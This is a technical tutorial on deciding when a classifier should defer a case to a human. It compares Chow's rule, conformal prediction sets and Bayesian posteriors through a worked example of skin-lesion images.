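# Uncertainty measures for deferring model decisions to humans: conformal, Bayesian and imprecise-probability approaches

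## Deferring a decision to a human

In deferral, a machine-learning model decides some cases and hands the rest to a human. The model is usually a classifier, a program that takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. A plain classifier labels every input, even a blurred or unfamiliar photograph. Deferral adds another possible output, "pass this case on", and a rule for when to produce it. Researchers have studied such rules since the 1950s under names such as the reject option, selective prediction and abstention.

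*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) separates "learning to reject", where the designer ignores who receives the rejected case, from "learning to defer", where the designer accounts for that expert's accuracy. Here, "deferral" covers both, and a single fixed penalty includes the human's errors for now. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) names two kinds of rejection, for ambiguity and for novelty. A case is ambiguous when its features fit more than one label, like a mole with some of the marks of melanoma. It is novel when it is unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a burn given to a model trained only on images of moles.

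Reporting a model's confidence to a human differs from deferring a decision to one. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a telehealth doctor who looks at a patient's skin photograph alongside a model's predictions. If the model gives a moderate probability to a rare but deadly condition, the doctor may send the patient straight to a specialist. The doctor decides every case and can discount a probability that looks wrong. Under deferral, no human looks at the cases that the model accepts, so an overconfident probability can lead to a wrong label that goes uncorrected.

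A deferral rule consists of a score that ranks cases and a threshold that determines which ones the model defers. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) writes the score as a function g and the threshold as τ. The model returns its label for an input x if g(x) ≤ τ and otherwise abstains. Almost any quantity that tends to rise with the chance of error can serve as g, such as one minus the model's highest probability or the disagreement among several separately trained models. The scale of g hardly matters, because if it changes without reordering the cases, τ can be adjusted to match.

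For any given human workload, the best rule accepts the cases with the lowest chance of error. If a rule accepts a case with a 30% chance of error and defers one with a 10% chance, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors without changing the workload. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. They consider three versions of the problem, which assign a loss to each deferral, cap the average loss among accepted cases, or fix the smallest share of cases that the model must accept. In all three, an optimal rule accepts cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and defers those above it, with a random choice where needed for cases exactly on it. Only the threshold's position differs, and finding it for a given error target is a separate problem.

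### Chow's rule

The version with a price on deferral goes back to Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Let a correct label cost nothing, a wrong label cost 1, and a deferral cost d, a number between 0 and 1. Take a case with features x, and write p for the true probability of its most likely label, given x. If the model acts, its best choice is that label, which is wrong with probability 1 − p. Acting therefore costs 1 − p on average. Deferring costs d whatever the truth turns out to be. Deferral is the cheaper choice when

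d < 1 − p, which is the same as p < 1 − d.

Chow's rule is to defer a case to a human when the probability of the most likely label is below 1 − d, where d is the loss from deferring and a wrong label has a loss of 1. When that probability equals 1 − d, deferring and predicting have the same expected loss. The total loss is a sum over cases, and the decision on one case does not affect the loss on another, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case minimizes the expected total.

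The threshold, 1 − d, depends only on d, so it stays the same if a disease becomes rarer, even though p changes for many images. With K labels, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/K, so the model never defers once d reaches 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two labels.

Real errors are seldom equally serious. Rabanser's example is a missed disease compared with an unnecessary follow-up test. The same reasoning applies when losses differ. For each label, the model multiplies the loss from every possible mistake by its probability and adds the results. It then chooses the label with the smallest total, or defers if that total exceeds d, the loss assigned to deferral. However, there may be no believable value for d. Franc and colleagues point out that d is hard to state when errors and deferrals are measured in different units, such as missed cancers and minutes of a dermatologist's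 time.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the deferral rate changes with the threshold, d. When d rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the model also accepts the cases whose chance of error lies between those values. If they make up 2% of all cases, the model's errors as a share of all cases rise by about 0.6 percentage points. Adding up such steps from d = 0 gives the whole curve of errors against deferrals, and requires no labelled cases if the probabilities are the true ones.

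### The missing probabilities

No model has the exact probabilities that Chow's rule requires. In the rule, p is the true share of images with exactly the same features for which the best label is right. No two photographs match exactly, so nobody can find that share by counting. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of such probabilities "impossible in practice", and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) adds that estimating them is especially difficult with deep neural networks.

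A neural network outputs numbers that look like probabilities. Its last layer yields one raw value per label, and a formula called softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1. As Hullman and colleagues explain, the formula does not make these numbers match real-world frequencies, and scarce data, biased data or the choice of architecture can push them further off. The highest softmax value is a traditional baseline for deferral and the score that takes the least computation. Rabanser describes it as overconfident on ambiguous, hard-to-classify and unrecognisable inputs, which a deferral rule is meant to catch. In Rabanser's experiments, a model's operator could also deliberately lower its confidence for a chosen group of people, and so deny them service, while overall accuracy stayed high.

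The rule can tolerate some error in p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels and d = 0.2, where the model acts if p is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors in p matter only when they move it across the threshold, so a method can try to learn which side of the threshold p is on without estimating its exact value. This task is narrower, but it still requires a judgement about p.

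Another response is to correct the numbers until they are calibrated. Hullman and colleagues define calibration as agreement between stated and realised rates, so that 70% of the labels to which the model gives probability 0.70 are right. This is weaker than having the true p for each image. A model that gave every image the population share of each diagnosis as its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which images to defer. Rabanser similarly notes that if a correction made after training only stretches or squeezes the scale of the score, it does not change the order of the cases and so cannot fix a score that ranks them badly.

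Conformal prediction, Bayesian inference and imprecise probability are three answers to this lack:

- Conformal prediction does without the true probabilities. It uses labelled cases from outside the training data to find out how badly the model's output can fit the truth, and returns a set of labels that misses the truth no more often than a chosen rate.
- A Bayesian model treats its own parameters as uncertain, updates them on data, and averages over them. The averaged probability takes the place of p in Chow's rule, and it is as good as the assumptions that went into it.
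- Imprecise probability declines to settle on one distribution. It keeps a whole set of them, so that p becomes a range, and the rule must then cover the awkward case in which 1 − d lies inside the range.

### Coverage, acceptance rate and other shared terms

Instead of a single answer, a method can give a prediction region, which is a set of labels for a classifier or an interval of values for a model that predicts a number. A large region signals high uncertainty. A region containing every label always includes the correct one but is never useful, so methods are compared by how small their regions are.

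Coverage is the probability that the region contains the true outcome (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). The usual target is 1 − α, where the error level α is the tolerated probability of a miss, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90% coverage. Much of the work on deferral, including that of Franc and colleagues, instead uses "coverage" to mean the share of cases that the model decides itself. From here on, "acceptance rate" means that share, and "coverage" refers only to regions.

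Conformal coverage and the acceptance rate can differ widely. A method may have 95% coverage while the model accepts only 40% of cases, because most of its regions contain several labels. Another model may accept 95% of cases without producing any regions. Readers of the sources have to check which quantity "coverage" refers to, sometimes from one paragraph to the next. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) combine conformal sets with deferral in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* and use "coverage" for both quantities in their introduction. Rabanser does the same in neighbouring paragraphs, and writes the lower bound on the acceptance rate as 1 − α, which normally stands for the conformal coverage target.

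Exchangeability is the assumption that the order of the data, including the new case, carries no information. Formally, every reordering of the data has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption, and so do random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. If a clinic changes its camera halfway through the year, its data violate the assumption because later images differ systematically from earlier ones.

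Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more training data would not remove it. For example, two moles can look identical in a photograph but have different diagnoses under the microscope. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. The distinction started in risk analysis and reliability engineering. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a survey of its formal versions, made it widely known in machine learning.

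*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) measures both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as expected loss. The aleatoric part is the expected loss of an ideal predictor that has the true probabilities. The epistemic part, called regret, is the actual model's additional expected loss. Suppose an image has true probabilities of 0.40 for harmless mole, 0.52 for melanoma and 0.08 for other, and a model labels it harmless. The label is wrong with probability 0.60. The ideal label, melanoma, would be wrong with probability 0.48, so the aleatoric part is 0.48 and the regret is 0.12. For a given classifier, the optimal version of Chow's rule compares the sum of the two with d. It therefore defers a case that no one could label reliably as readily as one that a better model would get right.

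### One image

The three approaches can be compared on a single example with invented figures. A clinic runs a classifier on photographs of skin marks. For one new image, the classifier outputs 0.70 for harmless mole, 0.22 for melanoma and 0.08 for other. The clinic counts a deferral to a dermatologist as 0.35 times as bad as a wrong label (d = 0.35). *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) studies a similar setting, testing a system that either accepts the model's label or passes the case to an expert. One of its two datasets is HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 magnified skin images in seven classes.

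The raw output gives the best label, "harmless mole", a 0.30 chance of error. This is below 0.35, so under Chow's rule the model reports a harmless mole instead of deferring. That result depends on assigning the same loss to every error. If missing a melanoma had a loss of 5 and other errors still had a loss of 1, the expected loss for "harmless mole" would be 5 × 0.22 + 0.08 = 1.18. The label "melanoma" would then have the lowest expected loss, at 0.78, but this is also above 0.35, so the clinic would defer.

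To compare with the classifier's output, the clinic has 99 calibration images with confirmed diagnoses that were not used in training. It also has records of past images similar to the new one. We consider two versions of this example. In the first, there are 10 similar images: 7 harmless moles, 2 melanomas and 1 other. In the second, there are 100: 70 harmless moles, 22 melanomas and 8 others.

The shares are nearly the same in both versions, but the larger sample provides much stronger evidence. If the true share of harmless moles among such images were one half, 7 or more out of 10 would still be harmless about one time in six, whereas 70 or more out of 100 would be harmless about once in 25,000. The right decision at one half would be to defer, but the raw output is 0.70 in both versions, so Chow's rule gives the same answer for both. Even a true probability of 0.64 would reverse the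 decision, so it matters whether the 0.70 is reliable.

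## Conformal prediction sets

For the skin image, conformal prediction drops a candidate diagnosis if the classifier has rarely given a correct diagnosis a probability as low as the one it gives that candidate. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the method to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002, and it is now more common because it requires training only one model.

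### Split conformal prediction

The split version relies on a calibration set, such as the clinic's 99 images. Training cases would be a poor yardstick. A model usually fits them better than it fits new cases, so a threshold taken from them would be too strict and would exclude correct labels too often. With n calibration cases, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse label y fits the model's output for input x. A simple choice, which Hullman and colleagues use as their example, is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
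2. Compute this score for every calibration case, using its confirmed label.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold q̂. If k is larger than n, set q̂ to infinity.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label and return the labels whose score is at most q̂.

For the clinic, n = 99, so at α = 0.10 the rank is k = 0.90 × 100 = 90. The new image has scores of 0.30 for harmless mole, 0.78 for melanoma and 0.92 for other. Suppose 34 of the 99 calibration scores are at least 0.30, 11 are at least 0.78, and 3 are at least 0.92. Then 88 scores are below 0.78 and 96 are below 0.92. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, so it is at least 0.78 but less than 0.92, and the prediction set is {harmless mole, melanoma}. At α = 0.15 the rank falls to 85, the threshold drops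 below 0.78, and only "harmless mole" remains.

The same sets come out of a calculation with conformal p-values. The p-value of label y is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s(x, y)) / (n + 1),

where the extra 1 counts the new case itself. The set contains every label with p(y) > α. The two forms agree because a label's score exceeds q̂ exactly when at least k calibration scores are smaller than it, and rearranging that condition gives p(y) ≤ α. For the skin image the p-values are 35/100, 12/100 and 4/100, or 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04. They are not probabilities of the three diagnoses, and they add up to only 0.51. A p-value of 0.04 means that a correct label would fit this badly, or worse, in about 4% of cases.

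The p-values contain more information than the set. *Quantifying Epistemic Predictive Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two cases with identical sets but very different p-values. An image with p-values of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.02 would get the same two-label set at α = 0.10 as the clinic's image, although its leading label fits far better.

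Full conformal prediction needs no separate calibration set. For each candidate label, the user adds the new case to the data with that label attached, trains the model on all n + 1 cases, scores each case and computes the p-value. The new case's score is comparable with the others because training treats all the cases alike, provided the order of the data does not affect training. Every labelled case serves for both training and calibration, which can make the regions smaller. However, the method takes much more computation, since the clinic would have to train three networks for every new photograph. A numerical outcome has infinitely many candidate values, and Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, describe an algorithm that works through a grid of values.

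### Why the sets reach their coverage

The proof for the split version relies only on a fact about ranks. Let S be the new case's score under its true label, which is still unknown. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when S ≤ q̂. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so are their n + 1 scores, because the same fixed formula produces all of them. Without ties, S is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so its rank is at most k with probability k/(n + 1).

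However, q̂ is the kth smallest of the n calibration scores, whereas this rank is among all n + 1. The difference turns out not to matter. If S has rank k or lower among all the scores, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it, so the kth smallest of them is above S. If S has a higher rank, at least k calibration scores are below it, and so is q̂. Coverage is therefore exactly k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than 1 to (1 − α)(n + 1), which gives

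1 − α ≤ coverage < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 99 images and α = 0.10, coverage is exactly 90/100. With 10 images, the rank is 10 and coverage is 10/11, or about 91%. The formula uses n + 1 because a clinic that took the 90th percentile of its 10 calibration scores would pick the 9th and get coverage of only 9/11, or about 82%. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the rank exceeds n and every set contains every label, so a clinic with 99 images cannot get useful sets at α = 0.005.

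Ties between scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds when they occur, but the upper bound can fail. For example, if a useless model gave every label of every image the same score, every set would contain all the labels and coverage would be 100%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) states the upper bound only for scores with a continuous distribution. A common remedy is to break ties by adding a tiny random number to each score, as Chau and colleagues do.

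The guarantee holds whatever the model's accuracy, even if the training images come from a different population, but the calibration cases must have no more influence on the score than the new case does. If the clinic has two classifiers and keeps the one that did better on its 99 calibration images, those images have helped to choose the score and the new image has not, so the guarantee no longer applies. The clinic should use other data to choose between the classifiers.

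### An average over calibration sets and cases

The probability in the guarantee is taken over both the random draw of the calibration set and the random draw of the next case. In practice, a clinic calibrates once and then applies the same threshold to thousands of images, so its long-run coverage depends on which calibration images it happened to collect.

If the cases are independent draws from one population and the scores have no ties, this long-run coverage exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. This is because replacing each score with the share of the population that scores no higher turns the n calibration scores into n independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the long-run coverage is the kth smallest of them. For the clinic, the parameters are 90 and 10, so the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. About 46% of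 possible calibration sets give coverage below 0.90, and about 6% give coverage below 0.85. With 999 images, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.01.

A clinic that wants more assurance can choose a higher rank, such as the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th, which amounts to running the method at α = 0.06. The chance that its long-run coverage falls below 0.90 then drops to about 6%, but the sets become larger. This calculation assumes that cases are independent. If they are only exchangeable, the whole calibration set can be unrepresentative, however large it is.

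Full conformal prediction offers no such assurance in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with probability close to α when n is large, the training data produce prediction sets that miss the truth on every new case. Average coverage is still 1 − α because coverage is higher with other training sets. The score is contrived, and ordinary ones may well behave better.

The 90% coverage is an average over cases. It describes the procedure, not the set for a particular image, such as {harmless mole, melanoma}. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that present split conformal prediction as a "personalized" or "individualized" measure of uncertainty, a mistake they compare to a familiar misreading of 95% confidence intervals. The procedure may reach 90% overall by covering nearly all of the easy images and far fewer of the hard ones. This is a problem for deferral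 because the hard images are the ones a deferral rule is meant to catch.

### Coverage for individual cases and for groups

A clinic would prefer 90% coverage for each individual image. Vovk (2012), Lei and Wasserman (2014) and Barber and colleagues (2021) showed that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee this and still give informative regions. The argument below follows the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

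Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage for every image, whatever the population. Let x be any image and y any label, such as a plainly harmless mole and the label "melanoma". A second population could be identical to the first except that, once in a billion cases, exactly this image appears with diagnosis y. The chance of drawing exactly this image from the first population was zero, so in the second population y is the right answer whenever x appears. The method must therefore include y in its set for x with a probability of at least 0.90.

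The method has only 99 calibration images, and the chance that the rare image is among them is less than one in ten million. Data from the two populations are therefore practically indistinguishable, so the method must include y almost as often when the data come from the first population as when they come from the second. The difference shrinks to zero as the extra case becomes rarer. Since x and y were arbitrary, the method must include each label in the set for each image with a probability of at least 0.90.

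With three possible labels, the average set then contains at least 2.7 labels. A rule that doesn't use the photograph at all can reach this minimum by returning all three labels nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise. The result applies to inputs like photographs, whose exact values never recur. If the input can take only a few values, such as a patient's age bracket, the clinic can avoid the problem by calibrating separately for each value.

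A weaker requirement might be 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 5% of patients, without specifying the groups in advance. One crude solution is to run the method at α = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so that even if all the misses fell in a single group, they would be at most 10% of its cases. At this level, the method needs at least 199 calibration images before it can exclude any label from a set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound for numerical outcomes which implies that no method can do much better than this crude solution.

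Guarantees are much easier to obtain for groups that the clinic names beforehand. The clinic sorts the calibration cases into these groups and computes a separate threshold for each, so the rank argument applies within every group. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction, and the groups may depend on the input, the label or both. Coverage varies more, however, because each threshold is based on fewer cases. If the clinic splits its 99 images evenly among three age brackets, each threshold is based on 33 images, and the standard deviation of long-run coverage within a bracket rises from 0.03 to about 0.05.

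Grouping by label matters in medicine because overall coverage can meet its target even when the sets miss many cases of a serious disease. If 85% of the clinic's images show harmless moles, 10% melanomas and 5% something else, sets that cover 95% of the moles, 85% of the others and only half of the melanomas still have 90% coverage overall. With grouping, the clinic compares the candidate "melanoma" only with calibration images of confirmed melanomas, and does the same for the other labels. The sets then reach 90% coverage for each true label.

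This works poorly when a label is rare. If only 8 of the 99 calibration images are melanomas, the smallest possible p-value for that label is 1/9, or about 0.11. This is more than 0.10, so every set contains "melanoma", whatever the photograph looks like. A model that acts only on single-label sets could then never decide by itself that a mole is harmless. The remedy is to collect more melanoma images, at least about 1/α in total.

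### Scores and the size of the sets

The rank argument works for any score, even an uninformative one. If the score were a random number unrelated to the image, each label would still enter the set with a probability of about 0.90, but the average set would contain 2.7 of the three labels, as many as under the rule that ignores the photograph. Caprio and colleagues likewise note that coverage holds for any score, while the size of the regions depends on the score.

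Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2019) studied the score used so far, 1 minus the label's probability. Bary and colleagues call the resulting method the Least Ambiguous Classifier (LAC). If the probabilities are the true ones, it gives the smallest average set size of any method with the same overall coverage, leaving aside ties. Adding a label to the set for one image adds 1 to the total size, and it adds the label's probability for that image to the expected number of correct sets. To reach 90% coverage with the smallest average set size, we therefore add the most probable pairs of image and label first and stop when the target is met, which amounts to using one probability threshold for all images.

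Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow, the average size of the LAC sets converges to the smallest possible. If the estimates are poor, coverage still holds, but the sets are larger. They therefore recommend using conformal prediction with a good model, not in place of one.

LAC can achieve the smallest average set size by letting most of the misses fall on hard cases. Suppose half of the images are easy, with true label probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and half are hard, with 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18. With a threshold of 0.32, LAC gives the easy images one label and the hard images two, for an average of 1.5. Coverage is 98% for the easy images, 82% for the hard ones and 90% overall. A method that had to reach 90% on both kinds, and that always returned the same set for the same image, would need all three labels for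 the hard images, for an average of 2.

Adaptive prediction sets (APS), which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2020, aim for more even coverage. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) gives the score of a label y as the total probability of all labels ranked above it, plus u times the probability of y itself, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. For the skin image, the scores are 0.70u for harmless mole, 0.70 + 0.22u for melanoma and 0.92 + 0.08u for other. Labels are added to the set from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to roughly the threshold, so a hard image, whose probability is spread over many labels, gets a larger set. If the probabilities are the true ones, APS gives the smallest sets that reach the target coverage for every single input. Estimated probabilities don't guarantee this, though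 coverage tends to be more even than under other scores.

When a model has hundreds of labels, APS can produce large sets with many very unlikely labels. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty to the score of low-ranked labels. The user has to choose the size of the penalty and the rank at which it starts. Of the three scores, LAC suits a user who wants small sets on average, APS suits one who cares about coverage on hard cases, and RAPS suits one who wants something like APS without so many unlikely labels.

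Javanmardi and colleagues also prove a newer result about the size of prediction sets. They replace the true probabilities with a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions that are all treated as plausible. In their example, the probability of label A lies between 0.6 and 0.7, that of B between 0.3 and 0.4, and that of C between 0 and 0.1. The set {A, B} then contains the outcome with probability at least 0.9, whichever distribution is true. Their method gives each label a probability of entering the prediction set and minimizes the sum of these probabilities while keeping coverage of 1 − α under every distribution in the credal set. This gives the smallest expected set size with coverage for each individual input.

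This does not contradict the impossibility result, because it relies on the strong assumption that the credal set contains the true distribution. When nobody can justify this assumption, the method needs calibration cases with known label probabilities, such as images that many people have labelled. It then reaches the target with high probability over the calibration data. Most clinics have only one confirmed diagnosis per image, so for them the result is more useful as a benchmark than as a method they can apply.

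The choice of score also matters for numerical outcomes. If a model predicts the thickness of a lesion, the simplest score is the distance between the predicted and measured values. The resulting interval is the prediction plus or minus q̂. It has valid coverage, but its width is the same for every patient, so it doesn't help decide whom to refer. Dividing the distance by an estimate of how much the outcome varies for similar patients gives wider intervals for harder cases. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) starts with a model's estimates of a low and a high quantile of the outcome, then moves both ends of that interval outwards or inwards by the same amount to achieve the required coverage. With either of the last two methods, a clinic can defer cases whose intervals are wider than it can tolerate.

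### Acting on a single label

The usual deferral rule for a classifier follows directly from the set. If it contains one label, the model reports that label, and if it contains several, a human decides. Bary and colleagues build their system on this rule. For the clinic's image, the LAC p-values of 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04 determine the outcome at every error level:

| Error level α | Prediction set | Decision |
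|---|---|---|
| below 0.04 | harmless mole, melanoma, other | defer |
| 0.04 to just under 0.12 | harmless mole, melanoma | defer |
| 0.12 to just under 0.35 | harmless mole | report a harmless mole |
| 0.35 and above | empty | defer |

Raising the error level α shrinks the prediction sets, so at first the model acts more often. Past a certain point, some sets lose their only label, which explains the last row. An empty set always counts as a miss because it cannot contain the true label, and the method permits misses in up to a share α of cases.

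Under LAC, an empty set is a sign of ambiguity. The set contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If q̂ is 0.45, the threshold is 0.55, so an image with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets an empty set. Bary and colleagues therefore defer cases with empty LAC sets, and they point out that raising α beyond some level sends more cases to the experts instead of fewer.

An empty set has the opposite meaning under APS, where only very confident predictions produce one. No labels rank above the most likely label, so its score is u times its own probability, which can exceed q̂ only if the probability does. Suppose q̂ is 0.85. If the most likely label has a probability of 0.97, its score is 0.97u, which exceeds 0.85 when u is above about 0.88, or roughly one time in eight, and the set is then empty. If the most likely label has a probability of 0.60, its score can't exceed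 0.85, so the set is never empty. Empty sets occur because the random term u reduces coverage that would otherwise be above the target. Bary and colleagues accept the model's label when APS or RAPS produces an empty set. A system that handled all empty sets alike would make the wrong decision under one score or the other.

For LAC, the single-label rule is closely related to Chow's rule. If the cut-off 1 − q̂ is above 0.5, at most one label can reach it, so the model acts when its highest probability is at least 1 − q̂ and defers otherwise. This is Chow's rule with d = q̂. If the cut-off is lower, more than one label can reach it, so the decision also depends on the second-highest probability. At α = 0.10, the clinic's cut-off is between 0.08 and 0.22. The most likely of three labels always has a probability of at least one third, which is above this cut-off, so the model acts exactly when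 the second most likely label falls below it.

In both situations the calibration data only set the cut-off, so they cannot improve a bad ranking, just as rescaling a score cannot. A classifier trained only on moles may well give a burn a single-label set.

The clinic must also choose α, and the coverage guarantee does not settle that choice. The guarantee bounds misses over all cases, including those that go to the dermatologist, so it does not limit the error rate among the accepted cases. Bary and colleagues try different values of α on 700 labelled cases and keep the one that gives the model and its experts the highest joint accuracy.

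If a model defers every case whose prediction set doesn't contain exactly one label, a small average set size doesn't guarantee few deferrals. If 100 images all have two-label sets, the average size is 2 and a human sees every image. If 50 images have one label and 50 have three, the average is the same but the human sees only half. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) propose a score designed to minimize the probability that a set doesn't contain exactly one label. They compared it with LAC- and APS-type scores on image classification and on multiple-choice questions for language models. The new score made single-label sets more frequent, in some cases by over 20%, and barely changed the average size.

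Sending fewer images to a dermatologist at the same coverage helps a clinic that is short of dermatologists. But the permitted number of misses stays the same, so a larger share of them can fall on images that nobody checks.

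## Bayesian posteriors

Conformal prediction takes the classifier's probabilities as given and measures how badly they fit confirmed diagnoses. Bayesian inference instead starts with a probability distribution over everything the clinic doesn't know and updates it with data. Ten past images and a hundred can therefore lead to different decisions, even when the share of each diagnosis is the same in both sets.

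### From prior to posterior

Write θ for the unknown parameters of a model. In the skin example, θ consists of three numbers: the true shares of harmless moles, melanomas and other diagnoses among images like the new one. The prior, p(θ), is a probability distribution over θ before the data arrive. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the observed data D if θ is the true value. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that its total is 1:

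p(θ | D) = p(θ) p(D | θ) / ∫ p(θ) p(D | θ) dθ.

The result is the posterior distribution. It describes θ, but the clinic needs the probability of the next diagnosis. The posterior predictive distribution supplies this by averaging the probability of each label over the posterior:

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Suppose the clinic starts with a uniform prior, under which every combination of the three shares is equally plausible. This prior is the member of the Dirichlet family, with densities proportional to θ₁^(a₁−1) θ₂^(a₂−1) θ₃^(a₃−1), in which all three a's equal 1. Ten images with 7 harmless moles, 2 melanomas and 1 other have likelihood θ₁⁷θ₂²θ₃. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is Dirichlet with parameters 8, 3 and 2. The predictive probability of each label is its parameter divided by the sum of all three. In effect, the uniform prior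 adds one imaginary image of each diagnosis to the records.

| | Ten similar images | A hundred similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior parameters | 8, 3, 2 | 71, 23, 9 |
| Probability of harmless mole | 8/13 = 0.615 | 71/103 = 0.689 |
| Probability of melanoma | 3/13 = 0.231 | 23/103 = 0.223 |
| Probability of other | 2/13 = 0.154 | 9/103 = 0.087 |
| Expected loss of "harmless mole" | 0.385 | 0.311 |
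| Decision at d = 0.35 | defer | report a harmless mole |
| 90% prediction region | all three labels | harmless mole, melanoma |

The regions in the last row are highest-density regions. Each adds labels in descending order of predictive probability until the total reaches 1 − α. With ten images, the top two labels total only 11/13 (0.846), so the region also includes the third. With a hundred, they total 94/103 (0.913), so two are enough. A highest-density region for θ is built the same way, from the values with the highest posterior density. Any region for θ with posterior probability 1 − α is a credible region. Cutting off 5% of the posterior probability at each end gives a 90% credible interval for the share of harmless moles, which runs from 0.39 to 0.82 after ten images and from 0.61 to 0.76 after a hundred.

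A rule that defers unless the region contains exactly one label would defer both images at α = 0.10. A Bayesian region contains exactly one label if and only if the highest predictive probability is at least 1 − α, so at α = 0.35 this rule makes the same decisions as Chow's rule with d = 0.35.

Chow's rule does not use the width of the credible interval. If the clinic knew θ₁, the label "harmless mole" would have an expected loss of 1 − θ₁. This loss is linear in θ₁, so its average over the posterior depends only on the posterior mean of θ₁. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, make the same argument for doctors who treat a patient when the risk exceeds a threshold, since they need only the posterior mean of the risk. With a hundred images there is still a 19% posterior probability that the true share is below 0.65, in which case deferring would have had a lower expected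 loss. The model still assigns the label because doing so has a lower loss than deferring when averaged over the whole posterior.

With ten images, the model defers because the prior lowers the mean from 0.70 to 0.615. Another common default, the Jeffreys prior, adds half an imaginary image of each diagnosis instead of a whole one. The probability of a harmless mole is then 7.5/11.5, or 0.652, so the expected loss is 0.348 and the model acts. Few clinics could give a reason to prefer one of these priors to the other. With a hundred images the choice hardly matters, since the expected losses are 0.311 and 0.305. One way to handle this sensitivity is to keep a set of priors, which leads to the credal sets of imprecise probability.

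### Coverage over the prior and coverage for one clinic

Bayesian regions have exact coverage in a particular sense, and the proof takes one line. Imagine a great many clinics. Each has its own θ, drawn from the prior, and its own data, drawn from the model with that θ. Among the clinics that happen to have the same data D, the share whose θ lies in the credible region C(D) is the region's posterior probability, which is 1 − α by construction. Averaging over all possible data sets changes nothing:

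P(θ ∈ C(D)) = E[P(θ ∈ C(D) | D)] = 1 − α.

Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, give a version of this argument for nested families of credible regions. The argument also applies to regions for the next label, except that their coverage can exceed 1 − α because a region must include or exclude each label entirely. The result holds for any sample size and for each data set separately, whereas conformal coverage is an average over calibration sets. However, it requires θ to come from the stated prior and the data to come from the stated model.

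An actual clinic has one θ, and its prior may be far off. Suppose it borrows a prior from a screening programme in which nearly all marks are harmless, and gives that prior the weight of 100 imaginary images (95 moles, 3 melanomas and 2 others). At the clinic, the true shares for images of this kind are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. After ten such images, with 6 moles, 3 melanomas and 1 other, the predictive probability of a harmless mole is 101/110, or 0.92. The 90% region therefore contains only that label and misses the correct diagnosis 40% of the time. Chow's rule also accepts the label. After 1,000 images in the same proportions, the probability falls to 695/1,100, or 0.63, and the model defers.

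The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes this recovery in general. Under its conditions, the coverage of a credible region for a fixed true θ approaches 1 − α as the data grow. In the version that Bochkina (2022) reviews in *Bernstein - von Mises Theorem and Misspecified Models*, the conditions for independent data are roughly these:

- The model includes the true distribution and has a fixed, finite number of parameters.
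- A single value of θ fits best, and it doesn't lie on the edge of the permitted range.
- The log-likelihood is smooth near that value, and its average curvature there, the Fisher information, is finite and positive in every direction.
- The prior density is continuous near that value. It must also be positive there, since no amount of data can revive a value that the prior has excluded.

The prior's influence then vanishes, and the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate of θ. Its variance is the inverse Fisher information divided by the number of cases. The estimate itself would vary by the same amount if the clinic could collect its data again, so a credible region is also a confidence region.

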